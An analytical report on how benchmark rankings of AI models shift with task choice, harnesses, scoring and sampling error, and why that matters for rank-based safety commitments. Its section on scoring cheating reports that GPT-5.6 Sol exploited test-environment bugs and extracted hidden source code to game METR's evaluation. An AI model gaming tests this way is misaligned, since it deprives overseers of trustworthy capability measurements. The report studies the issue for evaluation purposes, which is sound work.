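# Stability of AI Benchmark Rankings and Their Use in Voluntary Safety Commitments

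## Leaderboards and commitments that depend on rank

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by their scores on one benchmark or a combination of them. Developers cite leaderboards when they announce a model, and journalists use them to report who is ahead. Since 2023, several AI companies have published voluntary safety commitments describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Some of these commitments depend on whether the company is ahead of or behind its competitors.

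A commitment that depends on rank works only if someone can determine who is ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. If Anthropic had promised to slow down whenever it led, its FrontierSWE v2 result would have required it to slow down, but its AutomationBench result would not.

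If a voluntary commitment depends on rank but names no benchmark, the company that would have to slow down will often be the one choosing the benchmark. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a narrower promise of this kind. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies and will then use its best judgment.

### From a model to a rank

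To rank models, an evaluator selects tasks, runs each model on them inside a harness, scores the outputs, combines the scores and sorts the results. Competent evaluators could make different choices at nearly every step.

The first step in building a benchmark is choosing its tasks. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier broad benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. They expect AI to matter far more in some industries than in others, so they chose eleven domains, including chip design, quantitative trading and software engineering, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking the most expensive models, but a civil service deciding which model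 to buy would want a different set of domains.

The harness is the software around a model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. A leaderboard therefore ranks models in particular settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes an "Intelligence Index", lists entries such as "Gemini 4 Carbon (high)" and "GPT-6 Astra (max)". Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also mentions that Gemini 4 Carbon did worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, though some of that difference may be due to the tool.

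Benchmark designers choose how to score answers. Deducting points for wrong answers favours a model that declines to guess, while counting only right answers favours one that always tries. The best model scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall and hallucination, which has a scale from -100 to +100.

A model's rank also depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns scores on several benchmarks into one order. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index combines nine evaluations. Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, with 59 points, although it had the top score on only four of them. The people who set the weights in such an index decide how much a better score on one evaluation offsets a worse score on another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also puts many benchmarks on a single scale in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, but it estimates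 each model's position statistically.

A leaderboard's order depends on which systems someone chose to include, and some of the strongest may be missing. OpenAI restricted its model GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A list of generally available models would not have shown that lead while it lasted. Leaderboards also rank models, whereas the commitments are made by companies. A company might count as ahead because of its best public model or its best internal one, and the two can give different answers.

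### Rank reversal, real change and near ties

Rank reversal occurs when two unchanged systems swap places because someone has altered the tasks, the weights, the aggregation rule or the set of systems being compared. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164.

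A change in rank is real when it comes from a change in the models, such as the release of a new one. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index when it appeared and took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon.

News about rankings often mixes changes in models with changes in benchmarks. Later in the same month, Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, first on GDPx. Both the benchmark and the OpenAI model differed from those in the Artificial Analysis result, so a reader of the two headlines could not tell whether OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic or whether GDPx suited its model better. Finding out requires scoring the old and new models on the same tasks, with the same harness and weights. This matters for a promise to slow down when ahead, because a company's obligations under such a promise are meant to depend on what companies build, not on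 when someone else revises an index.

Rankings are most likely to reverse when two systems are nearly tied, meaning the gap between them is smaller than the measurement error or the effect of reasonable changes in method. Before Fable 5.2 arrived, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was one point behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6 Astra was two points behind. A modest change in the index's weights could plausibly reorder the three companies.

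Deciding what counts as "reasonable" in that definition takes judgment. Narrowing Epoch's index to software engineering moved Fable 5.1 by five points relative to Astra, more than twice the original gap. Someone worried about AI systems that automate AI research, much of which is programming, might prefer the narrower index and consider the overall gap a near tie at most. Someone interested in mathematics would disagree, since Astra set a record on the mathematics version.

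### Kendall's tau

Statisticians often measure how well two whole orders agree with Kendall's tau. The method is to take every possible pair of systems and check whether the two stand in the same order in both lists. With *C* pairs in the same order, *D* pairs in opposite order and *n* systems without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Identical orders give 1 and fully reversed orders give -1.

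Tau gives a swap at the top of a ranking the same weight as a swap at the bottom. Suppose one leaderboard has four models in the order A, B, C, D and another has them in the order A, B, D, C. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on CD, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the second order is B, A, C, D instead, the rankings still disagree on only one pair and tau is still 0.67, but the leader is different.

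The problem gets worse with longer lists. Ten models make 45 pairs, and swapping the top two lowers tau from 1 to 0.96. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the same swap lowers it only to 0.99. A study could therefore report almost perfect agreement between two leaderboards that have different leaders. Tau can also be low when the leader is the same, as with the orders A, B, C, D and A, D, C, B, which have a tau of 0.

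For the three models on FrontierSWE v2 and AutomationBench, tau is -0.33, because only one of the three pairs, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, is in the same order on both. Three models are too few to show much about how benchmarks agree in general. Tau is still useful for checking whether two benchmarks measure roughly the same thing, but whether a commitment that depends on leading applies is determined by the top two or three places and the gaps between them.

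### Absolute thresholds and rank-based commitments

Many safety commitments avoid rank by using an absolute threshold, a fixed score or capability that triggers the commitment regardless of what other developers have. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes these as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not ready. In the primer's main example, the trigger is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The notes suggest a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

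*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Most of those policies do not rely heavily on benchmark scores, though METR names xAI and Magic as the exceptions. A threshold can include a comparison and still be absolute. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk is based on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that competitors' releases cannot change.

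A rank-based commitment is a promise whose trigger or scope depends on how a developer's models compare with those of others. It can lead to a very different result from an absolute threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Every model in a ranking, including the last, could equally be above a threshold set for safety reasons.

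Measuring a model against an absolute threshold is also hard. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that a model may look weaker than it is because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or stronger because it memorised similar tasks. A rank-based commitment has these problems for both the developer's own model and a competitor's, and the developer may not be able to test the competitor's model properly or at all.

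Rank enters commitments in four main ways:

- A **lead clause** applies when the developer is ahead, as in Anthropic's promise to delay work under certain conditions for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- A **trailing pledge** is a promise not to release models that move ahead of the best available ones.
- An **escape clause** releases a developer from a commitment when a less careful competitor is ahead or, in wording the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests, "close to building more capable models than ours".
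- A definition of scope by **"the frontier"** limits a commitment to models at or beyond the best existing level, as in Anthropic's rule, described by Tech Trenches, that it will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to develop more capable ones.

### Why a developer would tie a promise to rank

The argument for a lead clause starts from the fact that one company's restraint does not determine the overall level of risk. Anthropic gives this as its reason for moving away from a policy that required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the argument goes, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the front of the field. But a company with a clear lead can pause to work on safety and still be ahead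 when it resumes.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies stated that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as this argument assumes. Their statement is good evidence of how the situation looks from inside, but it does not show that a company that slowed down would lose its place at the top to a less careful one.

How long a leader can delay without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A lead clause could therefore allow some weeks or months of extra work, but much less if the leader is nearly tied with a rival.

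Slowing down leading developers may also slow the followers who learn from them, which on balance helps the case for slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on computing power or research methods would reduce the lead more. These estimates are about two countries and may not apply well to rival American companies that each train strong models of their own.

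Anthropic had a second reason for changing its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an absolute threshold that triggers very expensive protections gives a company an incentive not to declare that it has reached the threshold. This criticism is fair, but a lead clause, which requires a company to slow down when it leads, has the same weakness. It gives the company an incentive to conclude that it does not lead, and with several leaderboards to choose from, the company may easily find one that supports that conclusion.

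The trailing pledge has a different rationale. A release that moves the frontier shows competitors what is possible and gives them a new target, so a company that stays behind the best available models avoids adding to the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this. He argues that a company can pull others towards better safety practices more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and adds in a note that it can still do so from behind, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues from this note that if a company can set standards from second place, the extra influence of first place has to be worth the extra racing it causes.

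Neither writer measures either effect, so it is hard to say who is right. Their disagreement explains why careful people have proposed opposite commitments. A lead clause makes sense if a careful company does more good in front, and a trailing pledge makes sense if the harm of moving to the front outweighs the good of the company's example.

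## How test conditions and sampling error change the order

Two companies could agree to use a single benchmark to decide which of them leads and still disagree about the result. A score depends on how the evaluator marks doubtful answers, what software surrounds the model and which results the developer publishes. It also depends partly on luck, whose effect is the easiest of these to calculate.

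### The standard error of a score

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the many that its designers could have written. Another sample of the same difficulty would give the same model a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task picked at random. Its result on one task is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, so

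SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that scores 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, which is about 4 points either way.

The difference between two models' scores includes sampling error from both. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points and the 95% margin is about 5.7 points. A four-point gap, such as 72% against 68%, would then be within the margin, although a leaderboard would rank one model above the other.

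Comparing the models task by task can narrow this margin a good deal. Both models usually attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones, so much of the luck is common to both and cancels out. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only model A solves and *c* the share that only model B solves. The gap between them is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

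Suppose models A (72%) and B (68%) get different results on only 50 of the 500 tasks, with A alone solving 35 and B alone solving 15. The standard error falls to 1.4 points and the margin of error to about 2.7, so A's four-point lead is larger than the margin. A reader cannot do this calculation from the two overall scores alone.

### Repeated runs and resampled tasks

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If *pᵢ* is the chance of solving task *i*, and the evaluator runs every task *K* times, the variance of the score is

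(1/*n*) × [variance of *pᵢ* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*K*]

The variance of *pᵢ* reflects luck in the choice of tasks, and the other term reflects luck in the runs. With one run per task, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Extra runs per task shrink only the other term. A hundred runs are no better than one if a model always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, but they remove nearly all of the error if it has a 70% chance on every task.

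Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much random variation between runs changes a ranking. They ran 20 models 80 times on every question of four 30-question mathematics competitions and used average accuracy over all 80 runs as the reference order. They then ranked the models using one run at a time. Even with the best ranking method they tried, the average Kendall's tau between the single-run rankings and the reference was only 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the competition, and 0.87 when all 120 questions were pooled. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.78 among 20 models means that about 21 of the 190 pairs are ordered differently from the reference.

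Only a few models usually compete for first place, and a single run is less predictable for small groups. When Hariri and colleagues repeated the analysis with random groups of five models, average agreement hardly changed, but agreement varied far more from group to group. On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, the standard deviation across groups was about 0.21 with five models and 0.06 with fifteen.

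There is evidence in the same study that how a model picks its words can change the order by more than chance would. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word. On HMMT 2025, the hardest competition, the greedy order agreed with the 80-run order at a tau of 0.64, whereas ordinary single runs averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both settings are valid, so a leaderboard's order can depend on which one it uses.

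In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks instead, using greedy decoding, which suppresses random variation between runs. They tested 11 open models on 15 benchmarks, drew 100 random samples of tasks and compared the resulting rankings. The average tau between two samples was 0.76 in mathematics, 0.73 in general reasoning and 0.58 in knowledge and understanding. A tau of 0.58 means that two samples order about one in five pairs of models differently.

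These figures probably exaggerate the instability of a full benchmark, because they come from shortened versions with about 35% of the original questions. But the models tested were unusually easy to tell apart. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and their average scores on the full benchmarks ranged from 28% to 69%. Leading commercial models are often much closer together, so a benchmark that ranks a varied group well may still fail to separate the top two.

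### Confidence intervals for ranks

A rank-based commitment depends on a model's rank, which a margin of error on its score does not directly give. An evaluator can work out a range of possible ranks by testing every pair of models for a clear difference in score. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it clearly beats.

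The table below does this for five imaginary models with independent scores on 500 tasks. The middle column uses a 95% margin for each pair. Five models make ten pairs, so there are ten chances of a false alarm. The last column uses a stricter margin to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole table to at most 5%.

| Score | Possible ranks, each pair at 95% | Possible ranks, whole table at 95% |
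|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 72% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 70% | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 66% | 3–4 | 1–5 |
| 58% | 5 | 4–5 |

By the stricter standard, four of the five models could be first, including one that scored eight points below the leader. Comparing the models task by task would narrow these ranges. An evaluator with the individual results can also draw new sets of 500 tasks from the original ones, allowing repeats, and rank the models on each set. The evaluator can then report the range of ranks that each model holds in 95% of the sets.

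Hariri and colleagues mention two other ways of handling near ties. An evaluator can rank models by the lower end of their confidence intervals, which penalises a high but uncertain score, or report the probability that one model is better than another. The probability is more useful for a lead clause, because a company could state in advance whether the clause applies once it is more likely than not to lead, or only once it is 95% sure. In the table, the model at 74% is the best guess for first place, but we can't be 95% sure that it leads.

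### How to score cheating

More tasks and more runs reduce sampling error, but evaluators still have to decide how to mark disputed answers. METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need to complete the task.

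Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. For comparison, METR estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

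| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Above |

The first row follows METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* used that figure to put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Either of the other treatments would put Sol's point estimate ahead of both.

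The evidence does not establish any of these orders. Both stated intervals include 16 hours, and the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound. When METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval is very wide because no data remain for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

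Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, since a benchmark that rewards cheating doesn't measure what its designers intended. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a small change in the instructions could move Sol up or down a ranking without any change in its ability.

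METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This judgment is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

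### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring formula squares the ratio of the person's actions to the model's, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person on a level scores 1% instead of 10%.

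When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same tasks.

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps during a game. In the Standard harness, Astra selects what to record in its visible notes and keeps those notes throughout the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to make room for more (compaction). ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

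| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. That could be a real effect or bad luck in one run, and we can't tell which from the table because ARC Prize bases each result on a single run. Repeating the tests would be expensive, since the Standard runs of Astra cost between $26,000 and $50,000 each.

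ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed. At Astra's launch, a widely shared comparison put Astra's Adapter score of 99.9% next to Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW admits that it printed the comparison without a caveat. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, so it was still ahead of Sol, but mixing the two harnesses made its lead look much larger.

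A dispute in July 2026 came closer to reversing an order. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, beating the previous record of 7.8%, held by Sol. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the official harness, which deleted its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. After OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

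Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% are not comparable, although The Decoder reported the result as a claim that Sol beats Opus 5. OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, whereas Opus 5's score came from a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize does not publish. The two sets differ in difficulty, though not consistently. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, yet with the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set. A fair comparison would also give Opus 5 a comparable chance to benefit from a better harness. TNW reports that Nvidia later built one with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

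ARC Prize has a good reason to distrust harnesses that people build for particular games. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill seems to have come from the people who built the harness. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, which are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. A shared minimal harness can be unfair to a model if its developer trained it to rely on such features. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some of Claude's features.

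The choice of harness should depend on the purpose of the test. A company checking whether its model has crossed an absolute threshold should use the strongest harness it can find, because a malicious user might do the same. Ranking models this way would require an equally serious effort to find the strongest harness for each one, and a company has little reason to make that effort for a competitor's model.

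### Faulty tasks

Some benchmark tasks have faults, such as a mistake in the answer key or tests that reject a correct program. These faults lower scores but do not necessarily change the models' order. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible for every model and the rest are typical, each model's expected score falls by a tenth of its value, so the order stays the same.

Faulty tasks can change the order when they affect models differently, for instance if one model has memorised a wrong answer that the key accepts, or exploits a bug in the test as Sol did. Faults matter most when scores are close to the maximum. If two models solve all 480 sound tasks in a benchmark of 500, any gap between their scores comes from the 20 faulty tasks.

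Qian and colleagues looked for questions that might be faulty by counting how often a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family failed. Judging from their score, this happened in roughly 12% of comparisons on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and about 1% on a set of science questions. A small model may just guess well, so this pattern doesn't prove that a question is faulty, but a high rate is a reason to check the questions.

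The authors then built shorter benchmarks from the questions that scored best on their quality measures. The models' overall order stayed mostly the same, with a tau of 0.93, but Qwen3 8B fell from second place to fourth. Qwen2.5 72B had led Qwen3 32B by 62.0% to 61.9% on the knowledge benchmarks, but it trailed by 81.3% to 85.7% on the selected questions.

The new order is not necessarily correct. The method assumes that a larger model is better than a smaller one from the same family, and it treats questions that contradict this assumption as defective. Removing those questions tends to help the larger models even if the questions are sound, which may be why the 8-billion-parameter model fell. Experts could avoid this problem by checking the answer key without knowing how each model answered.

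### Publishing the best result

Even a perfect benchmark gives a misleading order if developers choose which results to publish. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model instead of the one it released. If they were right, the leaderboard ranked a model that the public could not use. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the model came out, later said that the company had fudged the results.

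Selection can inflate a score even when the developer releases the version it tested. Suppose a developer privately tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variants' shared true ability plus a random error, so the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published score will be too high on average by about 1.2 standard errors with 5 variants, 1.5 with 10, and 2.0 with 27.

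This happens because a rare lucky score becomes likely with enough attempts. One variant has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true ability. The chance that all 27 variants stay below that level is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 46%. With 500 tasks and a true ability of 70%, the developer should expect to publish a score of about 74%. In the earlier table of five models, that increase would bring the third model level with the first.

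This calculation gives the largest effect that selection is likely to have among equally good variants. If all the variants take the same test, the choice of tasks tends to raise or lower their scores together, so the developer can select only on the part of the error that differs between them. When the correlation between their errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from about four points to two. Errors are closer to independent on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers, because the variants are asked different questions. If some variants are better than others, part of the winner's advantage is real.

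A developer can get a similar benefit from one model by running the test several times and keeping the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. TNW quotes them in its account of how OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publication. OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score it gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. It also raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score reflected a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell.

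These edits do not show that OpenAI chose numbers to suit itself. Two scores for Anthropic models on a health benchmark went up, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that results often change in the last hours before a launch, when details of the model and the test are not yet final. OpenAI explained the changes by saying that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, but Fable 5.1's score moved by almost ten.

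Chen suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Readers would then know about the revisions, but not about the runs and variants that a company never published. An outside evaluator can correct for this selection by retesting the chosen model on new tasks. Any luck that helped the model get chosen would not carry over, so its expected score would match its true ability.

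## How the choice of tasks changes the order

Even a score with no measurement error describes a model's ability only on the tasks in the benchmark. Models have different strengths, so their order can change with another reasonable set of tasks. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each released a strong new model, and which company led depended on the tasks.

### Who led in early September 2026

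Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In his blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) noted that Astra seemed to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published, but he also quoted Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index put Astra five points behind Fable. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* that the two models shared first place on a newer version of the index.

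The table adds some narrower measures and the two Epoch AI figures that Lee reported.

| Measure | What it covers | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 | Nine evaluations | 66 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | Ten evaluations | 53 | 53 |
| Epoch's index | Many benchmarks on one statistical scale | 164 | 166 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering | Software engineering benchmarks only | 167 | 164 |
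| Coding Agent Index | Programming inside a coding tool | 62 | 62 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work done by typing commands into a computer | 52.0% | 59.1% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 26.2% | 33.2% |

Astra leads on three rows and Fable 5.1 on two, but that count depends on which benchmarks are included. Artificial Analysis also found that Fable 5.1 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Adding those two would put Fable 5.1 ahead by four to three. Also adding AutomationBench, where Astra scored higher, would make it four each.

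Programming benchmarks alone don't show a clear leader either. Fable 5.1 was ahead on SciCode and Epoch's software engineering index, Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the two were level on the Coding Agent Index. Astra's seven-point lead on Terminal-Bench is also fairly uncertain, because with only 66 tasks, the standard error of each score could be as large as six points.

Artificial Analysis reports that Astra reached the same index score as Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. That is a good reason for a buyer who cares about price to rank Astra first. The lower cost is less relevant to a commitment about dangerous capabilities, unless the danger comes from running a model very many times.

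### A reversal without a new model

Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in the week after Astra's launch. The revisions changed the order of Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, although neither OpenAI nor Meta had released a new version of its model. All scores below are for the models at maximum reasoning effort.

| Index version | Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
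| 4.1.1 (2–3 September) | 66 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.3 (by 9 September) | 53 | 48 | 53 | 47 |

All scores fell because the new tests were harder. Astra went from one point behind Muse Spark to five points ahead, and it caught up with Fable 5.1. Its lead over Muse Spark depended on reasoning effort. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Muse Spark 1.3*, Astra scores 50 at medium effort and 46 at low effort, compared with Muse Spark's 48.

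Astra and Fable 5.1 had already changed places in version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 4 September, the day after Astra's launch. Fable 5.1 came first and Astra second, and Meta was the third-ranked company. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The new tests favoured Astra over Muse Spark. Astra ranked just above Muse Spark on AA-Briefcase. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and the third-placed model 26.2%, so Muse Spark was at least seven points behind. GDP.pdf had a weight of 10%, so it alone moved Astra up by at least 0.7 index points relative to Muse Spark. The original gap between the two models was about one point.

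Muse Spark had done well on the tests that lost weight. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), its 52% on τ³-Banking, a test of AI agents, was the highest score of any model, and its progress on that test was the largest single reason for its improvement on the index. The Artificial Analysis version history records that the combined weight of τ³-Banking and GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, fell from 34% of the index to 15%. Astra had done worse than OpenAI's older model Sol on GDPval-AA, so it probably gained from that cut as well. Version 4.3 then removed τ³-Banking.

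This is a clear case of rank reversal, but we can't attribute it to the choice of tasks alone. Version 4.2 also corrected answer keys, rescaled some of the scores and gave slow programs more time to finish. Changes like these can affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading models and moved to a newer edition of τ³-Banking. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which is more than the gap that version 4.2 reversed. To isolate the effect of the tasks, Artificial Analysis would have to make one change at a time and rescore both models after each.

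Artificial Analysis had good reasons to revise the index. Muse Spark 1.3 already scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, and a test can't distinguish between strong models when they all score near the maximum. The revisions also raised the share of the index that uses private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. The company says it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. But a promise to slow down when leading this index would have bound Anthropic on 3 September and, depending on how it treated ties, might have lapsed within a week.

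The previous major revision had also changed the order. AIgazine, a small news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared first place on version 3.0 with 73 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 70. Version 4.0 then replaced tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge with tests of office work, physics and factual recall. The Decoder reported new scores of 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro, which put Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

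Version 5, which followed in October 2026, widened the gap between Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 to 20 points. It added tests of programming and scientific work and dropped four older evaluations, including GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives Astra 57 points, and its *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Meta's model 37. Points on different versions are not comparable, but Muse Spark 1.3, which once led Astra by a point, is now well below the median for models in its price range.

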